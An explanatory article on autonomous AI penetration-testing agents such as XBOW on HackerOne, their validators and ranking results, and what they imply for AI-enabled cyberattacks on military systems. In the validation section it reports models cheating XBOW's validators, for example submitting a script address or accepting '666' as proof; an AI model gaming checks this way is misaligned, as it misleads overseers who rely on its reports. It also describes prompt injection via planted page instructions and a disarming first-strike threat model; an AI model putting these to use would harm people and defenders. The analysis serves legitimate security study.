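# Autonomous penetration-testing agents on bug-bounty platforms, and what their results say about military targets

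## Bug bounties, penetration tests and the military question

An autonomous penetration-testing agent is software, built on a large language model, that looks for security flaws in a computer system and tries to break in through them. It works with the owner's permission and without a person directing each step. Since early 2025, companies have entered such agents on bug-bounty platforms, where organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. One agent, XBOW, reached the top of the US leaderboard on the platform HackerOne in mid-2025. People now cite such results as evidence in the debate over whether a state with superior AI could disable an opponent's armed forces through their computers.

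### Penetration tests

A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Testers use the tools and techniques that an adversary might use, according to *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

In a 2008 technical guide, the US standards agency NIST divides penetration testing into four phases. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals, and nobody touches the system. During discovery, the testers map the machines and services within reach, then compare them with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit each suspected flaw. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. Attack and discovery form a loop, because a tester who gets into one machine can install tools there and look for the next. According to NIST, most penetration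 tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would.

A vulnerability scan flags possible flaws, and a penetration test adds an attack phase in which the tester tries to exploit them to confirm they are real. NIST calls penetration testing labour-intensive and warns that it can damage the systems under test, even when the testers are experienced. Saving that labour is a large part of the commercial case for automation.

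Testers also differ in how much they know at the start. In black-box testing they get only the target's identity, as IEEE's *Penetration Testing* explains, while in white-box testing they get the source code, documentation and network diagrams. In gray-box testing they get something in between, such as an ordinary user's account.

### Bounties and disclosure programmes

A penetration test is a contract with particular people, whereas a bug-bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders, often anyone, for valid reports. In *VDPCollect*, Decker and Hantke (2026) date the first such programme to 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle for a bug in its operating system. Of the ten platforms they surveyed, HackerOne had the most public programmes, with 460. Payment usually rises with the severity of the bug. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs a platform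 for civilian departments on which reports fall into five severity grades and testing ends early if the prize money runs out (CISA, 2024).

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) gives outsiders a channel for reporting flaws, and usually offers thanks rather than money. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* compares bounty programmes to professional work and VDPs to volunteer work. Both normally include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules. US federal policy uses "VDP" to cover bounties and even pentests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020) notes, but HackerOne distinguishes VDPs from bounty programmes and ranks contributors separately in each.

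The rules also specify which systems outsiders may test and by what means. Decker and Hantke collected the rules of 843 programmes on four platforms and found 484 exclusions of denial of service (knocking a system offline), 422 of social engineering (deceiving staff) and 372 of automated scanners. A wartime attacker would ignore these limits, so in one way bounty results understate what an unrestrained attacker could do. The targets are also not the easiest on the web to attack. Decker and Hantke confirmed one type of cross-site scripting flaw on 0.16% of the domains in such programmes, against 0.49% of a comparison set of popular domains.

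### From submission to resolution

Someone who finds a flaw submits a report with enough detail for others to reproduce it. If the programme's owner has bought HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne's analysts check the reports first and remove invalid ones and duplicates, as one analyst describes in the company's *The View from the Other Side*. The remaining reports go to the owner, whose staff may still change the analysts' verdict or the severity rating.

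When the owner accepts a report, it becomes "triaged", meaning the flaw is real, live and awaiting a fix. After the fix, the finder may retest it, and the report closes as "resolved". If the analysts cannot reproduce the flaw, they ask for more information, and the report closes automatically after 30 days without an answer. HackerOne's *Report States* lists five ways a report can close and how each affects the finder's reputation score.

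| Closing state | Meaning | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Real flaw, now fixed | +7 |
| Informative | Accurate, but needs no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | Somebody already knew | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the earlier report |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate flaw, or abuse or advertising | −10 |

The "informative" category covers reports outside the programme's scope and risks that the owner knows about and has accepted, so an informative report can describe a genuine weakness. Most submissions do not lead to a confirmed flaw. In April 2026 HackerOne reported that about 25% of findings proved exploitable, in a year when submissions had grown by 76%.

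### How HackerOne ranks contributors

Every account starts with 100 points, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. HackerOne awards seven points for a valid report at triage, before anyone has fixed the flaw, and takes them back if the report later closes as anything other than resolved.

Bounties add further reputation, depending on how they compare with the programme's average. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, and any other bounty above the average earns 25. A bounty at the average, or below it by no more than one standard deviation, earns 15. Anything smaller earns 10, as do a programme's first ten bounties until HackerOne recalculates them. A small bounty from a programme that usually pays little can therefore earn more reputation than a large one from a programme that usually pays well.

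Under these rules, many minor reports can earn about as much reputation as a few severe ones. Ten resolved reports with the smallest class of bounty earn 10 × (7 + 10) = 170 points, and three with the largest earn 3 × (7 + 50) = 171. Two further measures help distinguish such contributors. *Signal* is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and *Impact* is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two hackers with 141 points each, one with a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of 15.83, the other with a Signal of 2.09 and an Impact of 9.5. The first hacker is more accurate and tends to find more severe flaws.

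HackerOne leaves informative and duplicate reports out of the Signal average, so Signal is not quite an accuracy rate. A contributor could file a hundred informative reports and keep a perfect Signal. Programme owners still rely on it. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, limits submissions from anyone below a Signal threshold and gives newcomers up to four reports to prove themselves (GitHub, 2026).

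HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes many boards, with rankings by total reputation, by reputation from high and critical flaws, by class of flaw and by country. Most of them can cover bounty programmes, VDPs or both. The country boards rank contributors by reputation gained and include only those who have chosen a country in their profile. HackerOne now restarts the rankings every three months so that newcomers don't have to compete with veterans holding more than 10,000 points. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes a separate 90-day board that ranks contributors by their reputation multiplied by their percentile ranks for Signal and Impact.

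HackerOne ranked companies and individuals on the same list until August 2025, when it separated them after XBOW's rise. Since May 2026, its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to identify themselves and use a separate type of account.

In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins reported that XBOW had climbed to the top of the US leaderboard by reputation. This means only that XBOW had earned more points than any other account on the US list. None of the boards records how many targets a contributor tried and failed to break, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

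### The main classes of web flaw

Web applications take input from strangers, and many of their classic flaws come from handling it carelessly. In *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an attacker gets their own script to run in another user's browser as though it came from the site. Reflected XSS is carried in a link or request and affects whoever opens it. Stored XSS is saved on the site, in a comment for example, and affects everyone who views the page. Either way, the attacker can read what the victim sees and act as the victim.

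In *SQL injection*, as NIST describes it, an application puts a user's input into a database query without filtering it, and the database runs any commands the attacker included in that input. The attacker can read records, including passwords, and sometimes change or delete them.

Three other classes of flaw exploit the server's access to files and machines. *XML external entity* (XXE) flaws arise because XML, a common data format, allows a document to refer to outside files. A badly configured server fetches those files, so an attacker who submits such a document can read private ones. In *path traversal*, the attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the folder an application is supposed to serve, which can also expose private files. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), the attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf. The server often sits behind the firewall, so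 those requests can reach internal systems that the attacker could not contact directly.

The most serious class of vulnerability is *remote code execution* (RCE), which lets an attacker run commands or programs of their choosing on the server. This gives them a foothold, a first point of access inside the network.

An *open redirect* is much less serious. A link on a trusted site forwards the visitor to an address the attacker chooses, which is useful mainly for making fraudulent links look legitimate. *Cache poisoning* exploits the copies of pages that many sites store to respond faster. The attacker gets a harmful copy stored, and the site then serves it to later visitors.

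Other flaws involve permission and purpose more than malformed input. *Broken access control* means that an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they request. In a typical case, called an *insecure direct object reference* (IDOR), a user changes the invoice number in a request and receives another customer's invoice. HackerOne found that access control flaws made up 13% of valid reports on its platform between June 2022 and June 2023, the largest share when XSS was split into its subtypes. A *business-logic flaw* is a weakness in what the application allows by design, such as a refund process that a customer can trigger twice. Prins described it to CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, as a loophole in a workflow. The attacker gains whatever the process controls, which is often money.

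Most of these flaws give an attacker data or a user's account on a single application. Remote code execution also gives access to the network behind the application, and SSRF and SQL injection sometimes do too. Access to that network matters most in an attack on a military.

### How a military network differs from a website

Anyone can send requests to a public website at any time, so attackers can reach it the same way customers do. Armed forces also have public websites, but the systems they fight with are less exposed.

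The first difference is *segmentation*, the division of a network into zones with controlled traffic between them. Firewalls, virtual networks and separate user accounts can all divide a network this way, according to NCSC advice reported by DIGIT, a technology news site. Segmentation makes it harder for an attacker to go from one compromised machine to others, which is called *lateral movement*. The NCSC also wants office computers clearly separated from the systems that control physical machinery. Companies segment their networks too, so this is partly a difference of degree.

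An *air gap* is the extreme case, in which one network has no connection to another. Requests from the internet cannot cross it, but people carry software updates, removable drives and maintenance laptops across. A remote attacker therefore has to work through supply chains or insiders, which takes patience.

Military targets also include the *embedded* computers in weapons such as aircraft and missiles. Each is built for a narrow task, exchanges messages with the others over internal wiring, and often runs specialised software that few outsiders have seen. These computers generally have no web pages to probe, and an attacker may need the hardware itself, or a good copy, to start looking for flaws.

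*Monitored enclaves* are zones with their own access rules where defenders record activity and watch for intruders. A bounty hunter can fail thousands of times against a website with little consequence, but a handful of failures inside a monitored enclave may reveal the attacker to the defenders, who can then disconnect machines, change passwords and start searching.

The bug-bounty record includes some military systems. Hack the Pentagon, which USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon* identifies as the US government's first bug bounty, took place in 2016. Over 24 days it found nearly 140 flaws on public websites and paid out about $100,000, according to The Record's *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*. The permanent, unpaid programme that followed covers all of the Pentagon's publicly accessible systems, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* by DC3, the military's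 cyber crime centre. These include some industrial control systems and networked devices, but The Record noted around 2023 that classified systems remained off-limits. Reports to this programme therefore reveal a good deal about the military's publicly accessible systems but very little about the systems behind them.

### The inference

The argument examined here starts from the fact that AI agents already find exploitable flaws in many real websites, including some whose owners pay for security and invite attack. The agents work without rest, and many copies can work at once. Military software is also written by fallible people, so it too contains flaws. The conclusion is that a state whose AI was far ahead of its opponent's could find enough flaws in command networks, communications and weapons to carry out a disarming cyber first strike, a single surprise attack that disables the opponent's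 forces and leaves it unable to retaliate. This follows only if the attacker can also reach the flaws across network segments and air gaps, go unnoticed throughout the preparation, and make the effects arrive together on nearly everything the opponent could use to hit back.

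## How an autonomous agent finds and proves a flaw

XBOW is the best documented of these agents because its developers have written a good deal about its design. They have a product to sell, but a competitor has also published a detailed criticism.

According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company first tested the agent on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player must exploit a deliberate flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The company then had the agent search open-source programs for unknown flaws, with access to the source code. Next, it tested the agent on live systems through HackerOne in a black-box setting.

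### Choosing what to attack

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up could afford to attack, so XBOW built software to choose among them. The first job was to read each programme's rules. Many are written in ordinary prose, so XBOW used language models to work out which systems it was allowed to test, and staff did some of the sorting by hand. The process made mistakes, and one programme expelled XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners.

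XBOW then expanded each domain into its subdomains. Permission to test everything under example.com may cover a shop, a staff login page and dozens of forgotten test sites, each at its own address. A scoring system ranked the subdomains by signs such as login forms, the technologies in use, how a site redirected visitors, the number of reachable endpoints (addresses where the application accepts requests) and whether it had a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. XBOW listed these signs but not their weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a firewall raised or lowered a target's score.

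Large organisations often run many near-copies of the same site, and a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others. To find these copies, XBOW used *SimHash*, which condenses each page's content into a short fingerprint that software can compare quickly. Similar pages get similar fingerprints. XBOW also took screenshots with a headless browser, which software operates without a screen, and used a second kind of hash to compare how the sites looked. It then grouped similar sites and concentrated on distinct targets.

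This selection matters for the military argument because a bounty hunter can drop an unpromising site and try another of several hundred thousand, while an attacker who wants to disable a missile force has to get into particular systems, even if they score badly.

### Many short-lived agents

Once XBOW has a target, it maps the application's pages, inputs and login processes. XBOW reports that in one engagement the map contained 530 endpoints, while the customer's team had expected 15 to 30. A coordinating program then divides the assessment into hundreds of narrow tasks and gives each to a new agent.

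The agents are short-lived because errors accumulate. In its account of XBOW, *AI for Pentesting* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that a model that misreads a server's response early on tends to build on the mistake. A new agent starts without that history, while the coordinator keeps track of the whole test and directs agents away from areas that others have covered. If one agent gets stuck on the fourth step of a twenty-step attack, another may take a different route.

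XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes how a single agent, called a "solver", is assigned one part of the application and one class of flaw to look for. In each round, the model proposes an action, such as running a terminal command, a short Python script or a pentesting tool. XBOW's software vets the action, runs it and returns the output to the model. The software stops the solver after a fixed number of rounds, typically 80, because starting afresh is usually a better use of money than continuing, although some solvers would succeed later. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that engineers adjust the system when a task takes more than 100 attempts.

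Models give different answers to the same question, so one failed search is weak evidence that an area has no flaws. XBOW counts an area as covered only after at least four agents have examined it. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one of four would find it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, so the real chance is probably lower.

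Such thorough coverage also produces a lot of traffic that defenders could notice. Ziegler compares XBOW with GTG-1002, a 2025 intrusion campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. At the campaign's height, those agents made several thousand requests, sometimes more than one a second, and Ziegler puts XBOW's pace several orders of magnitude higher. An intruder can be quieter than a tester because it needs only one way in, while a tester has to check every possible one. A disarming strike would fall somewhere in between, because the attacker would need a way into almost every system that the opponent could use to retaliate.

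XBOW also restricts its agents for safety. Each agent gets only the tools its task requires, and software checks every action before it runs. According to *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (Ziegler, 2026), XBOW also enforces the permitted scope at the network level. A hostile state could remove most of these limits.

### Mixing models in one agent

In the spring of 2025 XBOW began switching between language models within a single solver, a technique it calls an *alloy*. At each round the software picks one of two models at random. The models share one conversation, and each receives the other's earlier replies as though they were its own. Switching models does not change the number of model calls.

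The idea suits a search that depends on a few good guesses. Suppose a challenge needs five insights, three of a kind that Anthropic's Sonnet usually produces and two of a kind that Google's Gemini does. Either model alone may fail, while an alloy gets a chance at all five. XBOW reported that its success rate on a fixed set of challenges rose from 25% to 40% and then to 55%. It also measured how often at least one of two solvers succeeded:

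| Pair of solvers | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Two that each mix both models | 68.8% |
| Two running only Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| One running Sonnet 4.0, one running Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Two running only Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |

Running one solver on each model did no better than running two on Sonnet, so the gain came from mixing the models within a single attempt, as an alloy does. The gain was largest when the models had different strengths. Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 had the lowest correlation between the challenges they solved (0.46), and their alloy improved most. Alloys of two Anthropic models only matched the average of the two, and including a much weaker model could make the result worse.

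Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, now offers alloys in its agent framework. But new models have mattered at least as much as alloys. Ziegler reports that adding GPT-5 alone more than doubled XBOW's performance, and XBOW now assigns each task to whichever model does it best.

### Why validation is the central problem

Language models readily report flaws that don't exist, even when they can run commands to check their suspicions. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk for XBOW at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt described an agent that seemed to have stolen a password file from its target. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read its own machine's password file instead.

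There is also a statistical problem, which Dolan-Gavitt illustrated with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate both ways: it is positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone with a positive result is ill:

P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.000099 ÷ 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098

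The answer is just under 1%. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% test positive too, which makes 9,999 false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to flaws. Suppose an agent makes a million checks, each testing one input for one class of flaw, and one input in 10,000 has the flaw it is tested for. (The actual rate varies with the software and the class of flaw.) An agent as accurate as the medical test would file 10,098 reports, of which 99 would be right. If HackerOne closed the other 9,999 as not applicable, the agent would gain 693 reputation points for the real flaws and lose 49,995 for the false reports. For 90% of its reports to be right while it still caught 99% of real flaws, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 91,000.

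XBOW uses separate software to check each claim. According to XBOW's abstract for the talk (2025), if the check is reliable, the agent can make any number of attempts without adding to the human work of reviewing the results. Without a reliable check, each extra agent produces more doubtful reports.

### How validators work

A validator requires a particular kind of evidence from the agent and tests it. Dolan-Gavitt sorted XBOW's validators by whether they need the target's cooperation and how much manual work they take.

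| Validator | What it looks for | Flaws it can confirm | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary planted by hand | A secret string from another user's private profile or an administrators' page | Business-logic and access-control flaws that leak information | Close study of one target |
| Canary planted automatically | A secret string from a file, a database or an internal web server | File reading, remote code execution, SQL injection, SSRF | Large scans of open-source software |
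| Direct check by ordinary code | The effect of the attack when code repeats it | Cross-site scripting, open redirects, cache poisoning | Bug bounties |
| Heuristic check | Signs that usually accompany the flaw | File reading, remote code execution, SQL injection, SSRF | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false positives |

Canaries give the strongest proof of a flaw. A canary is a random string, too long to guess, planted where an agent should not be able to reach it, so an agent that produces the string has almost certainly got in. Planting one requires control of the target or its owner's help. XBOW could plant canaries in copies of open-source programs from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, but not in a stranger's live website.

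To prove cross-site scripting on a live site, the agent submits a web address meant to trigger the flaw. The validator opens it in a headless browser and checks that the agent's script runs, usually by looking for a pop-up box with an agreed message. It also checks that the box appears on the target's own site. The open-redirect validator similarly checks that the browser starts on the target and ends up on a domain XBOW has chosen.

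SQL injection often produces no visible result, so XBOW measures response times. The agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The validator sends both and compares the delays. If the request for the longer pause reliably takes longer, the database is probably executing the injected commands, though a slow server can occasionally produce the same difference. If an application expects its input in an unusual encoding, the agent can adapt the requests, whereas a traditional scanner would fail.

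A stricter validator misses more real flaws. As proof that an attacker can read private files, XBOW could accept a request that returns one well-known system file. This test is easy to pass and lets more false claims through. XBOW could instead require a script that fetches any file by name, but that would reject real flaws that expose only some files. Thinkst (2025), a security company that reviewed the talk, judged that XBOW had accepted some missed flaws in exchange for few false alarms. XBOW's count of confirmed findings is therefore a lower bound on the number of real flaws the models came across.

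The models exploited weaknesses in the validators. The first cross-site scripting validator did not check the type of address it opened, so an agent submitted an address that was itself a script, which ran without any flaw in the target. In another case, XBOW had switched off the browser rule that keeps websites from interfering with one another, which let a model rewrite the browser's history. A third version accepted the number 666 in the browser's log as proof, but such a short message can appear there without any flaw. Dolan-Gavitt observed that cheating is easier than finding a new flaw. Canaries resist cheating better because a model can't easily invent the right string.

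De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the class of flaw. That is more believable than the zero claimed in the talk's title, and still very good for automated testing.

### Flaws that need judgement

Even retrieving a canary, a string planted on the target machine, does not always prove a flaw. Many programs for home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the machine, so an agent can retrieve the canary by using the program as intended.

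Insecure direct object references (IDORs) are access-control flaws that let one user fetch another's data, such as an invoice. They are harder still, because the same server response may be correct in one application and a serious leak in another. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, from the code-analysis company Semgrep, says that 78% of the IDORs Anthropic's Claude reported in the company's first study were false positives. In *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* (2026), XBOW's Alvaro Muñoz describes a suspected case that took about an hour to settle because no document explained what the application was supposed to allow.

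XBOW's first validator for these flaws was another language model. It listed arguments that a finding was real and arguments that it wasn't, then decided between them. It worked better than Muñoz expected, but it had no information on how the application normally behaved. XBOW added agents that log in as an administrator, a manager or an ordinary user, browse without attacking anything and record what each role can do. The validator now compares a suspicious result with those records. Muñoz reports a significant drop in false positives but gives no figures.

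This is hard to reconcile with the company's broader claims. In March 2026 Ziegler wrote that deterministic logic, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input, decided which flaws were real. Two months later Muñoz wrote that no deterministic check could decide whether flaws in this class were real. By December 2026 XBOW promised deterministic confirmation on its website only for classes of flaw in general release and labelled the others "preview". Its documentation has a separate category for possible weaknesses that the agents could not exploit.

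Validation therefore influences which flaws the agents are good at finding. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. Much of what a military attacker wants is harder to test for and confirm. Nobody can plant a canary in an enemy's command network, and there is no equivalent of a pop-up box to show that a missile launcher will fail when its crew tries to use it. The attacker could rehearse on a copy of the equipment if they had an accurate enough one.

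### The human part

People supplied the target's address and sometimes login details. XBOW's security team read each report before sending it to HackerOne, as the platform's policy on automated tools required. De Moor said the system ran by itself between those two steps.

It is disputed whether this process is autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the scale used for driverless cars, from level 0, where a person works without tools, to level 5, where software handles everything in all conditions. It places XBOW and similar systems at levels 3 to 4 because people review the results and handle unusual cases, and it treats validators as scripted tests that cannot settle a new kind of problem. A system cannot be level 5 if a person can veto the result at any point. Mayoral-Vilches leads work on CAI, a competing agent, and places it in the same range.

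Ziegler says people checked XBOW's findings for compliance but took no part in discovering or exploiting the flaws. An attacker would care most about how much skilled labour each success requires, and reading a report that comes with a working exploit takes far less of it than finding the flaw. A state could hire enough reviewers, but it would have more trouble when someone has to work out what an unfamiliar system is for.

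In the commercial product, the customer sets the scope, the testing hours and how far an attack may go, and can ask for a person to approve the first run. XBOW says on its website that findings are reviewed before the customer sees them, but doesn't specify whether a person or software reviews them.

### Agents built differently

Horizon3.ai's NodeZero relies much less on language models. It is also closer to the military problem because it can test internal networks. In these tests, the customer starts it inside the network to simulate an intruder who already has a foothold. It then moves laterally by attacking credentials, searching exposed data and exploiting misconfigurations and other weaknesses, according to *Internal Pentesting with NodeZero*.

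As it runs, NodeZero builds a graph of what it has confirmed about the network and uses it to plan routes. *AI in Horizon3* states that generative AI never creates or runs an exploit. The attacks come from a stock that the company has tested in advance. Language models suggest a next step when the system stalls, pick out users whose accounts look valuable and search stolen files for passwords. Using pre-tested attacks makes NodeZero more predictable than XBOW, but people at Horizon3.ai have to prepare them, so NodeZero's successes are weaker evidence that AI can invent new attacks.

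Aikido's design is closer to XBOW's. It maps an application from outside, or from its source code if the customer provides it, and sends hundreds of agents to attack different parts. Access to the code makes the test considerably stronger. Aikido says that other agents then check each finding, that the final report leaves out anything they can't confirm, and that most customers add human review when they need it. Cloudflare audits source code in a similar way, with validators that try to disprove each finding. If the checker is itself a language model, it may share the first model's mistakes. XBOW uses ordinary code for its checks to avoid this problem.

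CAI is an open-source framework for building agents. In an example from *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the framework scanned a local network, found a mobile industrial robot and logged in with the factory's default password. It then matched the robot's software version to known flaws. The robot was a kind of embedded system, but it had a web page and CAI was already on its network.

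CAI's agents specialise in tasks such as attack, defence or bug hunting and can pass control to one another. A person sets the goal and can supervise or interrupt. In the developers' bug-bounty exercises, people without security training used CAI to find real flaws at rates comparable to those of experts. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that CAI worked at least as fast as humans but did not match their strategic reasoning. At Rapid7, a security company that built agents for its own testers, people also decide what to test next and whether a weakness is exploitable.

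Any agent that reads a target's pages with a language model can be misled by instructions planted in them. *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article promoting a rival product, warns that any page, comment or hidden field may contain such instructions, and that there is no reliable way to prevent them from misleading the model. Bounty programme owners have little reason to plant them, but military defenders who expect AI attackers have strong reason to do so throughout their networks.

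## XBOW's record on HackerOne in 2025

Prins recounts that HackerOne began admitting AI agents, which it calls *hackbots*, under special rules in February 2025. By June one of them, XBOW, led a national ranking. XBOW's results are better evidence than a vendor's demonstration because they come from live systems whose owners judged the reports. But they are still observational, since XBOW chose its own targets, decided what to submit and published most of the figures.

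### Which rankings XBOW led

On 24 June 2025 XBOW announced that its agent had taken first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. It also announced a $75 million funding round on its blog that day, and Bloomberg's *One of the Best Hackers in the Country is an AI Bot* (2025) covered both.

Some readers had trouble finding the leaderboard that XBOW topped. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one participant in the thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* found that XBOW's profile didn't seem to match the claim. Another explained that the ranking was on the leaderboard for the second quarter of 2025, with the United States selected from a list of countries. XBOW was therefore ahead for one quarter, among accounts that had chosen to appear on the US board. Some coverage omitted these limits. Jacobs's *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human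 to top ethical hacker leaderboard* referred only to "the HackerOne leaderboard" and said XBOW had outpaced thousands of human hackers.

On 18 August, Waisman (2025) made the wider claim, in *XBOW on HackerOne*, that XBOW had ranked first globally for the second quarter. Waisman, XBOW's head of security, had also written the June post, and the two announcements describe the same three months. XBOW did not specify in either announcement whether it led the leaderboard for bounty programmes, the one for unpaid disclosure programmes (VDPs) or the one that combines them. A contributor could lead the combined leaderboard mainly through unpaid work.

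A quarterly leaderboard rewards a burst of activity. Hackers receive points when their reports are triaged, so established hackers start each quarter with points pending from earlier reports. XBOW had no such backlog and described its lead as surprising for that reason. It made up for this by submitting at least 885 reports in the 90 days before the June announcement, or about ten a day.

### What became of the reports

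XBOW reported nearly 1,060 submissions, but its breakdown adds up to 1,044, which leaves about 16 unexplained. In the same post, XBOW also wrote of "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, perhaps counting some that it never submitted to HackerOne.

| State in June 2025 | Reports | Share of all 1,044 | Share of the 886 decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% | 34.2% |
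| New | 33 | 3.2% | – |
| Pending | 125 | 12.0% | – |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% | 23.6% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% | 4.1% |

Owners had accepted 433 reports, counting both resolved and triaged ones. That was 41.5% of all reports, or 48.9% of those they had decided on. If they had later accepted every undecided report, the accepted share of all reports would have risen to 56.6%.

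HackerOne's own figure is close to this. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) says 49% of hackbot reports were valid in the year to June 2025. Hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports, according to Williams in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, and HackerOne (2025) counts over 560 valid ones. Only six hackbots submitted anything that year, according to Expert Insights' *HackerOne*, and most of the reports must have been XBOW's. The agreement is therefore mainly a check on XBOW's own figures and adds little independent evidence about AI agents.

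XBOW also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue, but its own breakdown shows that owners had not yet decided on 158 reports and that another 209 had closed as needing no action. The 36 "not applicable" reports are the clearest failures, and XBOW's staff withdrew most of them.

Dolan-Gavitt made a narrower claim on Hacker News under the name moyix, which also appears on Dolan-Gavitt's Black Hat slides. In frontpage's copy of the thread, Dolan-Gavitt said that all the reported flaws were real, that every report came with executable proof, and that many reports failed because of individual programmes' rules. Some owners refuse reports about another company's product even when they run it on their own servers, and some exclude whole classes of flaw, such as cache poisoning. XBOW's post explains many of the informative reports the same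 way.

That may well be right, since HackerOne's "informative" category includes accurate reports, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the reports. Dolan-Gavitt wrote that XBOW's bug-bounty findings were slow to be published because the affected companies had to approve publication, which is an ordinary constraint in bug-bounty work. Mayoral-Vilches still objects that the published walkthroughs leave out raw attack strings and reasoning steps, which a reader would need to reproduce the work.

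De Moor estimated a false-positive rate of 0 to 10%. Based on the table, the rate among decided reports was 4.1% if only the "not applicable" reports were false, which is within that range, and 27.7% if every informative report was false too. The lower figure is probably more accurate, given what "informative" means, but XBOW has not published enough to determine the actual rate.

Duplicate reports are mostly wasted effort for a bounty hunter, because somebody else reported the flaw first, but an attacker could still use the flaw if the owner had not yet fixed it. If all 208 duplicates were real, then 641 of the 886 decided reports, or 72%, described a flaw that an owner had accepted from XBOW or someone else. The true figure is a little lower, because HackerOne's rules allow for duplicates of invalid reports.

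### How serious the flaws were

XBOW published severity ratings for the reports of the preceding 90 days and attributed them to programme owners.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6.1% |
| High | 242 | 27.3% |
| Medium | 524 | 59.2% |
| Low | 65 | 7.3% |

A third of these reports were of high or critical severity, compared with 28% of valid reports across HackerOne (about 23,700 of 84,900, based on the totals in HackerOne's annual report). XBOW's findings therefore appear to have been at least as serious as everyone else's.

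However, the comparison is unfair to the others. The table covers 885 reports, but owners had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports in its whole time on the platform. At least 452 of the rated reports, more than half, were therefore duplicate, informative, not applicable or still undecided. XBOW has not published separate ratings for the accepted reports, which could have been more or less serious than the percentages for all the submitted reports suggest.

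Prins was more critical in an interview with CyberScoop, saying that some hackers earn a living from many small bugs while others look for a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group. Prins said such tools excel in volume but not yet in "business impact". In support, CyberScoop cited a score for XBOW of around 17 on a scale from 1 to 50. It called this a reputation score, but given the scale, it must be the Impact score, which is the average reputation earned per bounty.

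Under HackerOne's reputation rules, XBOW would average 17 points per bounty if 94% of its bounties had earned 15, the award for an average or slightly smaller bounty, and 6% had earned the maximum of 50. Other mixtures would give the same average, but in all of them most bounties were unremarkable by the standards of the programmes that paid them. The score leaves out reports that earned no bounty, and XBOW had many of those.

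De Moor disagreed with this picture and promised to publish examples of more complex bugs. Both views could be right, since a few dozen findings can be critical even if the average one is unremarkable. A military planner would care more about the critical ones. In its post, XBOW mentions remote code execution and SQL injection among its findings but gives no counts for either.

### The share of cross-site scripting

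Critics also objected that the points came largely from a single class of flaw, cross-site scripting. XBOW has not published a breakdown by class, but HackerOne's figures allow an estimate. According to Williams, 78% of valid hackbot findings were cross-site scripting, which leaves about 123 of some 560 valid reports for all other classes. Even if XBOW had filed all 123, they would make up 28% of its 433 accepted reports. Assuming that HackerOne's count includes all of XBOW's accepted reports, at least 72% of them were therefore cross-site scripting.

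Dolan-Gavitt conceded on Hacker News that there had been a lot of cross-site scripting, and said the main reason was that the flaw is very common. It was the most frequently reported class on HackerOne that year, but its 13,197 valid reports were only 16% of all valid reports. Its share of the hackbots' reports was nearly five times that, so the flaw's frequency can explain only part of the hackbots' results.

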